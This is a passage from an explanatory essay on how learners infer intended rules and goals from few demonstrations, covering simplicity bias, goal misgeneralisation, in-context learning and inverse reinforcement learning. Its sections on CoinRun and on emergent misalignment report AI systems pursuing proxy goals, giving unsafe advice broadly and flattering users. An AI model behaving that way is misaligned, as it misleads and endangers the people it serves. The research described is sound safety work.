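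Anyone who gives this reply also concedes that fitting the language requires data on what people meant. Singh and Gulwani relied on tasks with several correct outputs each, and Li and Ellis started from a hand-made set of problems. Those data, like the office's records, would then be the reason to trust the shortest rule.

The ranking also depends on whose data the designer uses. Natarajan and colleagues' ranking had learned to favour programs that write 3 February as 02/03, while some users prefer 2/3. Repeating two suitable tasks in the training data was enough to change this. Neither preference is a mistake, so no single ranking would suit both groups of users after one ambiguous example.

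An assistant in a new office with no records of earlier clean-ups could use a ranking from elsewhere, but people there may have deleted files for different reasons.

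## Which rule do neural networks and language models pick?

A neural network has no explicit function for ranking rules, but training still makes it more likely to learn some consistent rules than others. In many experiments, the rules that are easiest for a model to learn are not the ones people find simple, because what is easy for a model depends on its inputs and its earlier training. If the two matched, a few demonstrations might be enough to show a model what someone wants.

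### The easiest feature wins

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) trained networks on data in which several features could each predict the label. They measured a feature's simplicity by how many straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the two classes using that feature alone, so the simplest features need one piece.

One data set paired handwritten digits with photos. Every image in one class showed a 0 above a car, and every image in the other showed a 1 above a truck. A network could learn to classify the images by the digit, the vehicle, or both. After training, the researchers swapped in random photos, and separately swapped in random digits. Random photos had no effect on accuracy in any of the four network designs tested, while random digits reduced accuracy to chance. A network trained on the photos alone got 95.4% right,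 so the photos were not too hard to learn from.

The networks relied on the simplest feature even when it predicted the labels less accurately than the others. In another data set, the simple feature could predict at most 95% of the labels, while each complex feature could predict all of them. Networks trained without the simple feature learned the complex ones and made no errors on new cases, but networks trained with it ignored the complex ones and got about 5% of new cases wrong.

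A network's reliance on the simple feature would be hard to notice from its behaviour, because its confidence stayed high even when the complex features contradicted the simple one. Combining several independently trained networks did not help, because they all relied on the same simple feature and still did not use the complex ones. So agreement among networks is weak evidence that only one rule fits.

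These data sets were artificial. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) explain that earlier researchers used such data because they had no general, rigorous definition of a feature. The paper gives one for networks with a single hidden layer and shows that these networks have the same bias.

A feature that is easy for a network to learn isn't necessarily short to describe in words. P and O are equally long in the assistant's four-symbol language. But a network that reads a list of files can find ".pdf" at the end of a name, while it has to compare two dates to tell whether a file is old. After being shown three old PDFs, it would probably learn P, whichever rule the person meant.

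### The coin at the end of the level

In reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by rewarding it, the agent's goal can be underdetermined in the same way. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts on the left and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so "get the coin" and "go to the end" earned the same reward.

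The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. They call this *goal misgeneralisation*, where an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal.

Success rates can hide the problem because an agent heading for the end of the level often runs into the coin by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the coin in 59% of the test levels, compared with 55.5% for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that this small difference may only reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

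Langosco and colleagues give two reasons why an agent might learn a substitute goal: the substitute may depend on simpler features than the real goal, or it may provide more frequent feedback. They also trained an agent to reach a yellow line placed at random in a maze, so that it could not rely on position. When the agent then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time. Its training had not indicated whether colour or shape mattered, so if the designer had wanted it to reach lines, it would usually have gone to the wrong object.

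More varied examples greatly reduced the problem, even when only 2% of the training levels placed the coin at random. According to *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), varying the coin's position within the rightmost 20% of each level was also enough for the agent to learn to find coins anywhere. The maze required more variation. When the reward was always somewhere near the top right corner, the agent kept using location as a guide until that region was quite large.

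*CoinRun* used 100,000 training levels, so even 2% is 2,000 levels. Someone who deletes three files can't provide anything similar by accident. They would have to delete a recent PDF or an old spreadsheet on purpose, or the assistant would need a training method that retains several possible rules.

### Examples in a prompt

The networks described so far learned from thousands of examples, which gradually changed their weights. A language model can also learn a rule from a few examples in its prompt without changing its weights. Researchers call this *in-context learning*, and it is much closer to what the assistant does with three deleted files.

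In *In-Context Occam's Razor*, Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues (2025) tested which rule small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, pick. They trained each transformer on two kinds of random sequences. The probabilities for the next symbol depended only on the last symbol in simple sequences, and on the last three in complex ones. A complex rule can imitate any simple rule by ignoring two of the three symbols, so a simple sequence always fits both kinds of rule. The trained transformer still based its predictions on the last symbol alone when given a new simple sequence, and used all three symbols when given a complex one.

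The researchers explain this with Bayes' rule. For a long sequence X, the logarithm of its probability under rules that use the last s symbols is approximately

log Pr(X | s) ≈ (fit of the best such rule) − ½ × V^s × (V − 1) × log T

where V is the number of different symbols and T is the length of the sequence. The last term is a penalty for flexibility. With three symbols and a sequence of 300, it comes to about 17 for the simple kind and 154 for the complex kind. If both fit equally well, the simple kind is then more probable by a factor of roughly 10 to the 59th. With a truly complex sequence, the better fit eventually outweighs the penalty, because it grows in proportion to T and the penalty grows only with its logarithm.

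This is the same penalty that counted against "decides file by file", so it doesn't help to choose among P, O and PO.

The preference also depended on the transformer's training data. When Deora and colleagues trained one only on complex sequences, it kept using the last three symbols even when the last one was enough. A transformer seems to acquire its preference for simple rules by training on a mixture of simple and complex tasks, since the preference isn't built into this type of network.

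They also tested GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, with strings of five to seven zeros and ones. One rule labelled each string with its first digit, and the other with the most common digit in three chosen positions. GPT-4 saw examples that fitted both rules, then a new string to which the rules gave different labels. Over 50 prompts, its answers matched the first-digit rule. When the examples fitted only the majority rule, its answers agreed more with that rule.

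This resembles the choice between P and PO, because one rule needs a single feature and the other needs several. However, the simple rule always used the first digit, so a bias toward the first position would have produced the same result. Both rules were also easy to express, and the test included no rule that is natural for people but awkward for a model.

Tamkin and colleagues tested people and language models on sentences in which either of two features could explain the label. People tended to pick out negation without being told to, but the language models of 2022 did not. When the instructions named the relevant feature, people made almost no errors, and only OpenAI's largest models trained on human feedback came close.

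The ranking changed when participants had to learn from examples alone. Across twenty sentences, with the correct answer shown after each, OpenAI's text-davinci-002 did significantly better than people but still well below an ideal learner. Tamkin and colleagues warn against calling this superhuman, because people may have become tired or distracted.

They then fine-tuned an older model, continuing its training on only 272 prompts. In each prompt, two features could explain the labels at first, and later examples showed which one did. The model improved greatly on features it had not seen during fine-tuning. Similar prompts without the ambiguity made no difference. Like the experiment with complex sequences, this suggests that models learn how to handle ambiguous examples from the mixture of tasks in their training.

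### Covering the observations without the simplest explanation

A model that would favour a simple rule if it found one may still fail to find it. Sun and Saparov (2025), in *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?*, gave models problems about invented categories arranged in a tree, like species within families. They removed some facts from the tree and asked the model to propose them, given observations that those facts would explain.

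Sun and Saparov illustrate the scoring with real animals. The simplest explanation has three hypotheses: all rodents are mammals, all mammals are hairy, and Fae is a tiger. A solver might instead propose that all rats are mammals and all squirrels are mammals, and add that all cats are hairy. This also explains every observation, but it takes five hypotheses in total. The score compares how many times, on average, each explanation's hypotheses appear in the proofs of the observations. The three intended hypotheses appear nine times, an average of three each. The five appear ten times, an average of two each, so the longer explanation scores 2 ÷ 3, or 0.67.

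All the models scored above 80% on the smallest trees with one missing fact. When several facts were missing, adding one level to the tree lowered most models' scores from above 80% to below 50%. GPT-5.4 and o3 did better than an older open model and often explained nearly everything on small trees. But they found the simplest explanation noticeably less often, and the gap remained as the trees grew.

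Models made some odd errors, such as reversing a relation (proposing that all mammals are cats) or offering an observation as its own explanation. In the folder example, the equivalent of the second error would be the rule "delete these three files", which fits the demonstrations perfectly but gives the assistant no further files to delete.

These results are consistent with the test with zeros and ones, where the simple rule was easy to find. In a large tree, finding the simple rule requires noticing that several small facts follow from one general fact. A model that stops at the first explanation that works will often miss the general fact, and people may do the same.

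### Right grids, unintended rules

The most direct evidence on whether the same rules are simple for models and people comes from the coloured-grid puzzles of Beger and colleagues. The set has 480 puzzles, 30 for each of 16 concepts such as "inside and outside" or "above and below". The designers meant them to be easy for people. One researcher graded each stated rule against the designers' rule, and a second reviewed the grade. In a check on 192 rules, pairs of graders agreed about 85% of the time.

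The models received each grid as a table of numbers from 0 to 9, each standing for a colour, and could run Python code. The last four columns show what kind of rule accompanied the correct grids.

| Solver | Puzzles with a correct grid | Intended rule | Fits the demonstrations but unintended | Incorrect rule | Could not be graded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
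| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| People | 73% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

The combined share of unintended and incorrect rules is 27% for o3, about the same for Gemini, 19% for Claude, and 7% for people. Judged only by its outputs, o3 would look slightly better than people at this kind of reasoning.

Many of the unintended rules used the numbers that encode the colours. In one "above and below" puzzle, the demonstrations contained two colours, one of which was out of place. The designers wanted solvers to notice the position of the odd colour, but in both demonstrations it also happened to have the higher number. o3 stated a rule in which "the largest non-zero colour" spreads upwards over the other one. Someone looking at the picture would be unlikely to think of this rule because the picture doesn't show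 the numbers, but "largest" is among the easiest properties to check for a model that reads them.

This is a practical case of Goodman's problem. The puzzle's designers and the model started with different basic terms, so different rules were simple for each. The wording of the rules also supports this explanation, since people's rules were much more likely to mention shapes, lines and other objects, while the models' rules were more likely to mention cells, rows and values.

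But a difference in vocabulary doesn't explain every unintended rule. In a puzzle about extracting one copy of a repeating pattern, o3 proposed a five-step rule: remove the background from each row, find the shortest repeating stretch, trim the rows to match, delete the empty ones, and then do the same vertically. It is hard to think of a language in which this is the simplest rule. Beger and colleagues suggest that models resort to such rules after easier patterns have failed.

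Unintended rules also worked less well on new grids. Combining the grades for correct and incorrect grids shows that o3 produced the right grid about 96% of the time when it stated the intended rule, but about 55% of the time when it stated an unintended rule that fitted the demonstrations. Checking its answer on the new grid would therefore catch only about half of these misunderstandings.

### How firm is the comparison with people?

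The human figures come from an earlier study, which collected no rules for incorrect grids. If all the ungraded rules for correct grids had been unintended or incorrect, the figure for people would be 26% instead of 7%, almost the same as for o3. That is unlikely, since many were missing or unclear. Excluding all the ungraded rules gives 9%.

Nobody has tested whether people who read the numbers instead of seeing images would take the same shortcuts. When the models received images, o3's accuracy fell to 29%. It stated the intended rule for 40% of the puzzles but often misread the grid. The shortcuts did not disappear, since about 30% of its correct answers still came with an unintended or incorrect rule. These results are hard to interpret because o3 could use Python to analyse the images, which may have turned them back into numbers.

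A stated rule might also differ from whatever produced the grid, but the two matched in more than 90% of the cases checked. On a subset of 48 puzzles, however, each model's rule received the same grade in all three attempts only about 55% of the time. A model may have no settled interpretation of a set of examples, even if its overall error rate hardly changes.

All three models date from 2025, and companies have since released much stronger ones, so the percentages may not hold for current systems. Beger and colleagues did not grade the rules of newer models, but they ran a preliminary test on GPT-5.2. They replaced each number in two public puzzle sets, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, with an arbitrary symbol, such as "!" for 0 and "?" for 1.

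| Puzzle set | Numbers, two runs | Symbols, two runs |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 77.2%, 80.8% | 63.2%, 67.1% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 22.5%, 23.5% | 16.8%, 13.5% |

The codes are supposed to be arbitrary, so a solver that used only the intended ideas should have done equally well with either format. The researchers think GPT-5.2 had overfit to the numbers in training and may have used numerical shortcuts. The drop alone isn't enough to tell whether it used shortcuts, because an unfamiliar format could make the grids harder to read even for a model with the right rule.

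Ahn and colleagues found that people also settle on unintended rules in such puzzles. People tend to make the same mistakes as each other, though, so a demonstrator who imagines how another person might misread an example has some chance of noticing the problem. The demonstrator is unlikely to anticipate a rule based on colour codes they have never seen.

### A narrow lesson learned as a broad one

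The choice between rules can matter much more in fine-tuning than it does for the colour of a grid. Suppose every example pairs a medical question with dangerous advice. A model could learn to give dangerous advice about medicine or about anything. Both rules fit the examples, and the broad one has one fewer condition, as P has one fewer than PO.

Models often learn something close to the broad rule, a result researchers call *emergent misalignment*. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models fine-tuned on bad medical, financial or sports advice gave misaligned answers to 27%, 35% and 27% of prompts outside those subjects, respectively. Most answers were still acceptable, so the models had not fully adopted the broad rule.

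The lesson may spread because a model reaches the general solution much more easily than the narrow one. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier work by Soligo and colleagues showed this using measures of efficiency and stability. This fits the digit and coin experiments, in which training found the easier of two solutions. Here the easier solution also has the shorter description in English.

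Zhang and colleagues looked for a narrower solution by fine-tuning one model on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules. A narrower solution would have shown up as a run that learned the financial examples at least as well as another but behaved clearly better outside finance, and they found no meaningful case of this. Behaviour outside finance mostly got worse as the model learned the examples better. They tried only one model and one set of examples, so a narrow solution may exist that these schedules couldn't reach.

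Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, had more success in limiting the spread. They fine-tuned five models to give unsafe advice on one subject and measured how often each gave it on others. After they converted the rates to a suitable scale, the points for each pair of subjects lay close to a single line, even though the models came from different families. Changing common settings, such as the learning rate, only moved a model along the line. The spread fell mainly when the model had learned less of the unsafe advice.

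By contrast, restricting training to the last three layers of the network reduced how much unsafe advice spread for a given amount of learning. For spread from medical advice to home repairs, the slope of spread against learning was 0.37, compared with 0.63 when only the first three layers could change. So the examples alone do not determine how broadly a network generalizes from them.

This method did not work for flattery. Models that learned to flatter users in answers to legal questions flattered them about as often on finance, security and sports, whichever layers the researchers trained. Perhaps the models barely distinguished these subjects when flattering users.

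The rule a model learns also depends on its earlier training. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a model on one task without any opening instructions can make what it learns later generalize more widely, even when the later training comes with particular instructions. The same examples can therefore teach one model a narrow rule and another a broader one.

A choice between two rules may not explain all of these results. Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned models on answers from a chemistry forum. The most downvoted answers caused more misalignment, but even the most upvoted answers caused some, and good answers seem unlikely to teach a rule about giving bad ones. Zhang and colleagues point out that any further training may weaken a model's earlier safety training, which could account for part of the effect.

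Evidence on how to reverse the effect is mixed. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found that a small number of correct examples suppressed the misalignment, even when they came from a different subject. If the model had learned "give bad advice about anything", good advice on any subject would count against that rule, much as a refusal to delete a recent PDF counts against P.

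*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes a similarly quick recovery, but attributes it largely to a difference in answer length. When the researchers evened out the lengths while keeping the meaning, models could switch repeatedly between good and bad behaviour. Answer length was another feature that happened to vary with the lesson, though the people who prepared the examples had not meant to teach it.

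## Can a demonstrator's goals be inferred from behaviour?

Most of the learners described so far look for a rule that reproduces the demonstrator's choices. A learner could instead work out what the demonstrator wants and then find a good way to achieve it. *Inverse reinforcement learning* takes this approach by inferring a *reward function* from an agent's behaviour. A reward function represents what the agent wants by giving a numerical value to each situation or action.

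In the folder example, a reward function for someone who means P might add 1 point for each deleted PDF and subtract 1 for each other deleted file. O and PO have similar reward functions. Knowing the reward can be more useful than knowing the rule. If the delete command failed on some PDFs, an assistant that knew the person wanted them gone could look for another way to remove them, even though the person had never demonstrated one.

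### Many rewards fit a perfect demonstrator

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, described the full set of reward functions for which a given behaviour is optimal. This set always includes a reward of zero for everything, because all behaviour is optimal under that reward, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out. Someone who didn't care about any of the files could delete three old PDFs and do no worse than by deleting something else.

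Less trivial rewards can also be impossible to tell apart. Suppose a person has 10 old PDFs and 40 other files, and deleting an old PDF is worth 2 points to them while deleting any other file is worth 1. If they have to delete three files, they will pick old PDFs. Subtracting 1.5 from each value would not change their picks, but it would change what the assistant should do next. Under the original values, the assistant should delete all 47 remaining files, because deleting any file is better than leaving it. Under the reduced values, it should delete only the 7 remaining old PDFs, because deleting any other file is worth −0.5.

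To choose among the rewards that fit, Ng and Russell added a criterion that favours those under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by a wide margin. This excludes the zero reward. But if a reward can single out individual files, the criterion also favours a reward for deleting exactly the three files the person deleted. The reward for PO does worse on this criterion because it makes any other old PDF just as good a choice.

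### Noisy rationality

Real demonstrators make mistakes, so many methods assume only that people are more likely to choose better options. This is called *noisy rationality* or Boltzmann rationality. The usual formula is

Pr(a | s) = exp(β × Q(s, a)) ÷ Σ exp(β × Q(s, a′))

where s is the situation, a is an action, and the sum runs over all available actions a′. Q(s, a) is the total reward the person can expect if they take action a and then act as well as possible. The number β describes how reliably they choose well. At 0 they choose at random, and at very high values they almost always choose the best option.

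Bayesian methods use this formula as the likelihood in Bayes' rule. In the folder example, suppose the person picks files one at a time from the original 50. Each pick is worth 1 point if they want the file gone and −1 if they want to keep it, and we ignore its effect on later picks. With a β of 1, they are about 7.4 times as likely to pick a given file they want gone as a given file they want to keep. The table shows the posteriors after the person picks three old PDFs, starting from the simplicity prior.

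| How reliably the person chooses | P | O | PO |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0 (at random) | 44% | 44% | 11% |
| β = 0.5 | 19% | 54% | 27% |
| β = 1 | 9% | 47% | 44% |
| β = 3 | 4% | 32% | 64% |

A person with a β of 3 almost never picks a file they want to keep, so the last row matches the result for random draws from the files a rule covers. If the person is less careful, the same three deletions are weaker evidence, and O ranks above PO. So the assistant's estimate of what the person wants depends on its estimate of how careful they are.

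Maximum-entropy methods instead pick the most non-committal reward that matches the demonstrations' feature counts, according to *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020). Here, those counts could be the number of deleted files that were PDFs and the number that were old. All three deleted files were both, so the method would predict that the person will keep picking old PDFs, with no preference among them. The inferred reward would count both features in favour of deletion, but it wouldn't show whether either one is enough on its own.

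A later version also allows for mistakes people may make in the future. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) illustrates this with a choice between a direct train and a route that is slightly faster if the traveller makes every connection. A perfect planner might take the faster route, but someone who could miss a connection may reasonably prefer the direct train.

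These models treat mistakes as random, but people often repeat the same mistake. Suppose the person means P, but the file list starts with the oldest files and they never scroll down to the recent PDFs. After six old PDFs, an assistant that assumes the person is careful would give PO a probability of 94%. More demonstrations of this kind would make it more confident in the wrong rule.

### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward

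Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask whether a learner can infer a person's reward without assuming in advance how the person makes mistakes. They describe behaviour as the result of applying a *planner* to a reward:

p(R) = π

R is the reward function. The planner p is the process that turns R into behaviour, including any biases, forgetfulness or false beliefs. The policy π is what the person would do in every possible situation.

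Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the learner already knows the person's policy, π, perfectly. It can predict everything the person will do, so it would learn nothing from further observation. It only has to split π into the right planner and the right reward.

For any reward, some planner produces the observed behaviour, because a planner can ignore the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann focus on three such "degenerate" pairs of planner and reward, and on a fourth pair that reverses both the true planner and the true reward. An assistant would behave very differently depending on which of these rewards it tried to maximise.

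| Planner | Reward | What the assistant would do |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: does what the person does, whatever the reward | 0 for everything | Anything, since all outcomes are equally good |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for doing what the person would do, otherwise 0 | Copy the person, including their mistakes |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for doing what the person would do, otherwise 0 | Anything except what the person would do |
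| The true planner, but trying to minimise the reward | The true reward with its sign reversed | Delete the files the person wants to keep, and keep the rest |

A learner that cannot rule out any reward also has no safe course of action. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem by Everitt and colleagues, which implies that every policy has a loss of at least half the largest possible loss under some reward.

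### Why a preference for short descriptions doesn't help

The usual remedy for results of this kind is a preference for simplicity. Armstrong and Mindermann measure it by the Kolmogorov complexity of the planner and the reward together. Their argument that the degenerate pairs are short has three steps:

1. Take the shortest pair that fits the behaviour. Applying its planner to its reward produces π, and this takes only a short extra instruction.
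2. Another short instruction turns π into any of the degenerate pairs. For the greedy pair, it is roughly "give 1 point to whatever π would do, and choose the action with the most points".
3. Each degenerate pair is therefore longer than the shortest fitting pair by at most a constant c, which depends on the programming language.

The fourth pair is also about as long as the true one, because it differs only by two minus signs. The planner −p reverses the sign of a reward and then applies p, so −p(−R) = p(R) = π.

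The constant matters here for the same reason it mattered for the folder's short rules. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that a contrived language could describe the true pair in one symbol and make the description of every other pair extremely long. They assume a "reasonable" language, in which operations such as negation and picking the highest number are short.

Even in a reasonable language, the true pair could be only a few bits shorter than its reverse. If the reverse pair's minus signs took four bits in total, a prior that halves with each bit would make the true pair 16 times as probable. That would still leave about a 6% chance that the person wants the exact opposite. No observation could reduce that chance, because both pairs predict the same behaviour.

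Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Armstrong and Mindermann show that counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't rule out the indifferent planner. Limiting only the planner's complexity, or only the reward's, doesn't help either, since each degenerate pair has a very simple planner or a very simple reward. Requiring the two to be equally complex would exclude these pairs, but one could build a new pair that meets the requirement by using one degenerate pair in some situations and a different one in the rest.

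These results show that the degenerate pairs are close to the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the true pair is probably much longer, mainly because it has to include detailed information about a person's biases, which the degenerate pairs leave out. One example is anchoring, in which an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of someone's social security number, affects how much they will pay for something. The true planner would have to specify how strong this effect is for each person, and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

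Judgments about which behaviour is irrational also differ between cultures and individuals, and a person's judgment may change after hearing an argument. A description of the behaviour alone may therefore not contain enough information to pick out the right pair.

### Normative assumptions

People nevertheless judge each other's goals all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share what they call *normative assumptions*, beliefs about which rewards are likely or what counts as roughly rational that nobody could learn from behaviour alone. In the folder example, one such assumption might be that someone who deletes a file and immediately restores it made a mistake.

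Economists derive preferences from choices by assuming that people choose rationally. Armstrong and Mindermann consider this an acceptable approximation in many cases, but point out that failing to reach an achievable goal does not mean that someone wanted to fail.

Their appendix considers whether looking inside the planner would help. In its example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a very strong hand that only two particular cards could beat. Bob is betting confidently, as if he had them. Alice stays in, which is consistent with two opposite goals. She may want to win the money and think Bob is unlikely to have the cards, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and take his confidence as a sign that he has them.

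If we could read the procedure in Alice's head, we could use it to infer her goal. If she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and stays in when it is above 50%, that would suggest she wants money. If she estimates the chance from Bob's behaviour and stays in when it is below 50%, she probably wants him to win. But this method requires assumptions too, because we need to know which parts of her brain represent the cards, Bob's behaviour and the chance of winning.

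### Could Occam's razor still be enough?

In 2019 the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo replied that simplicity might be sufficient. All three degenerate pairs contain a description of π. Suppose the shortest way to describe π is to state the true planner and the true reward, and apply the planner to the reward. The shortest description of each degenerate pair would then contain the true pair plus some extra instructions, so a search that began with the shortest descriptions would reach the true pair first. The evidence about biases shows that the true pair is complex, but not that it is longer than the shortest description of human behaviour, which is also complex.

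Kokotajlo also thought the argument would prove too much. Physicists explain events by combining laws with initial conditions, but someone could always propose instead that the universe began as an empty void, with a single law that lists everything that happens afterwards. Few people conclude from this that simplicity is useless in physics.

Armstrong answered that physicists have a different task. With unlimited data and computing power, they could predict every event, and their work would be done. A learner that could predict everything a person does would still have to decide which parts of that behaviour reflect what the person wants. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* makes the related point that we attribute preferences to people to satisfy them, which is a different purpose from predicting what they will do.

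*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post by Armstrong, compares general relativity with a theory in which invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. Either theory works equally well for making predictions. But two accounts of a person's preferences can make identical predictions and still give an AI system very different goals. A comment on the post describes someone who drinks coffee and has never tried heroin. On one account, they don't really want coffee and drink it because of some limitation, while on another, they would want heroin and are mistaken to avoid it.

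Armstrong added that two bits of information could rule out the three degenerate pairs, but others nearly as bad would remain. Ruling those out too would eventually amount to specifying the right pair by hand.

Kokotajlo seems right that nobody has shown the true pair to be longer than the alternatives. But his own hypothesis is also unproven, and even if it is correct, the true pair would be only a few bits shorter than its reverse. He himself suspected that simplicity would fail for another reason. The simplest account of a brain might have many parts that don't divide neatly into a planner and a reward, and someone would then have to decide which parts an assistant should serve and which it should correct.

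### What behaviour reveals if the planner is known

Most researchers avoid this problem by assuming a particular planner. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues worked out how much uncertainty remains under such an assumption, even with unlimited data (*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, 2022).

For a noisily rational person with a known β, they prove that behaviour determines the reward except for two kinds of change. One is *potential shaping*, which turns a reward R into

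R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s′ is the situation that follows s, Φ gives an arbitrary number to each situation, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The extra terms work like a loan that the person receives on entering a situation and repays on leaving it. The loans cancel out over time, so they don't affect which choices are best.

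The other change redistributes reward among the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the average the same. Suppose deleting a shared file works half the time and otherwise produces an error message. A reward of 2 for success and 0 for an error averages 1, and so does a reward of −8 for success and 10 for an error. Someone with either reward would behave the same way.

A perfectly rational person reveals less about their goals than a noisily rational one. If they never make a mistake, the learner finds out which options are best but not how much worse the others are. How often someone makes a particular mistake indicates how bad it is, because people make worse mistakes less often. For the same reason, when people compare two examples of behaviour, noisy judgments can be more informative than perfect ones. But this depends on the noise having exactly the form that the learner assumes.

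The remaining ambiguity is mostly harmless if the learner uses the reward in the environment where it learned it, because every reward that fits leads to the same optimal behaviour. In a new environment, the ambiguity can be serious. If deleting the shared file always succeeded, deletion would have a value of 2 under one of the two rewards and −8 under the other, so whether the learner favoured deletion or strongly opposed it would depend on which reward it had learned. Skalse and colleagues prove that if an action's outcomes have different probabilities in the new environment, the action could have any value under the learned reward.

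Observing the same person in several environments helps. In 2021 Cao, Cohen and Szpruch showed that a learner can identify a noisily rational agent's reward from its behaviour in two sufficiently different environments, or in one environment under two different discount factors. This doesn't solve Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, because the learner in that problem already knows what the person would do in every situation.

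The learner's assumptions about how the demonstrator plans may also be wrong. Skalse and Abate find that even a mild error in the discount factor, or in the learner's model of how actions lead to outcomes, can cause very large errors in the inferred reward. Most methods assume people discount the future at a constant rate, but behavioural research suggests their impatience is greatest over short delays. If the person with the folder stops after three deletions out of impatience, a learner that assumes more patience might infer that they want to keep everything else.

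A better model of the person should reduce such errors, and Skalse and Abate cite experiments in which it did. But Milli and Dragan's results with robots suggest that a designer can't rely on predictive accuracy alone to choose a planner.

### Intentions from one to three demonstrations

In practice, a system can infer a goal from a few demonstrations if it makes strong assumptions about both the planner and the likely goals. Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling (2025), in *Rational Inverse Reasoning*, built such a system for robots that move objects around a table. It represents an intention as a short Python program, which takes the objects in a scene as input and returns goals, their order and any constraints. For example, a program might specify that the utensils go in a pot, upright and in order of size. A separate planner computes the movements, so the robot can carry out the same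 intention with different objects in a different room.

The system learns in four steps:

1. It reconstructs the objects and their movements from one to three demonstrations.
2. A vision-language model, which handles both images and text, proposes programs that might describe the demonstrator's intention.
3. The planner scores each program by how rational the demonstrations would be if that program were the real intention.
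4. The vision-language model sees the scores and proposes better programs. After several rounds, the system chooses the program with the highest score.

The score uses noisy rationality twice, for the choice of an overall strategy and for the movements that carry it out. To judge a strategy, the planner generates others that would have achieved the same goal. A detour was probably part of the demonstrator's intention if a direct route was available, but it is weak evidence of what they wanted if there was no better route.

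Programs also score higher when they make specific predictions. Suppose someone places a mug on a coaster and keeps it upright throughout. "Put the mug on the coaster" fits, but most ways of doing that would tilt the mug. A program that requires the mug to stay upright makes the demonstration less surprising, so it scores higher. This is much like the size principle, and for three old PDFs it would favour PO.

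The researchers first tested the system on 35 simulated two-dimensional tasks. In 25 of them, the main difficulty was working out which objects mattered and where they should go, for example whether the target was the top of the table or its top right corner. The other ten added conditions, counting or a required order. The baseline used the same kind of model to propose and revise programs, but without the planner's scores. The table shows how often each system's chosen program did the right thing in new scenes.

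| Tasks | Demonstrations | Rational Inverse Reasoning | Without the planner's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 1 | 30% | 19% |
| Spatial | 3 | 59% | 22% |
| Spatial with added conditions | 3 | 24% | 14% |

Two more demonstrations nearly doubled the full system's success on the spatial tasks but hardly helped the baseline. The extra demonstrations presumably ruled out many wrong programs, but the baseline had no reliable way to tell which ones.

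On a real robot arm, the system succeeded in 42% of new scenes after one demonstration and 57% after three, which was 34 and 28 percentage points higher than the vision-language baselines. Removing only the planner's scores lowered success after three demonstrations to 10%. A baseline that also withheld the reconstructed scene from the model scored above 10%, perhaps because the model had been fitting its programs too closely to the demonstrated scene.

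The robot experiment covered only four tasks. The system found the intended program for three of them, whether it saw one demonstration or three, and the baselines found none. When the baselines succeeded, a wrong program had happened to produce the right arrangement, much as language models produced correct grids from unintended rules.

### How well do people read the same demonstrations?

Zandonati and colleagues also surveyed 24 people about the simulated tasks, and excluded one who misunderstood the instructions. For each task, participants watched one video and wrote down what they thought the demonstrator was trying to do. They then watched two more videos of the same task and revised their answer. GPT-4o judged whether each answer matched the intended program, and human reviewers checked its judgments.

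People were far from perfect. They did better than the system when both had seen the same number of demonstrations, but the system did better with three demonstrations than people did with one. The system matched people when the researchers accepted a correct program anywhere in its top five, and beat them when the researchers accepted one anywhere in its top ten. This comparison favours the system, because each person gave only one answer, but it suggests that the system often had the right program among its candidates and ranked another one higher.

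Armstrong and Mindermann's argument still applies to this system, because its designers made two normative assumptions. They fixed the planner in advance, and they relied on a vision-language model trained on human data to suggest plausible goals. A preference for short programs was only an optional part of the score, so these results are better evidence for assuming a roughly rational demonstrator with ordinary human goals than for favouring simplicity.

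### When the demonstrator could not show what they wanted

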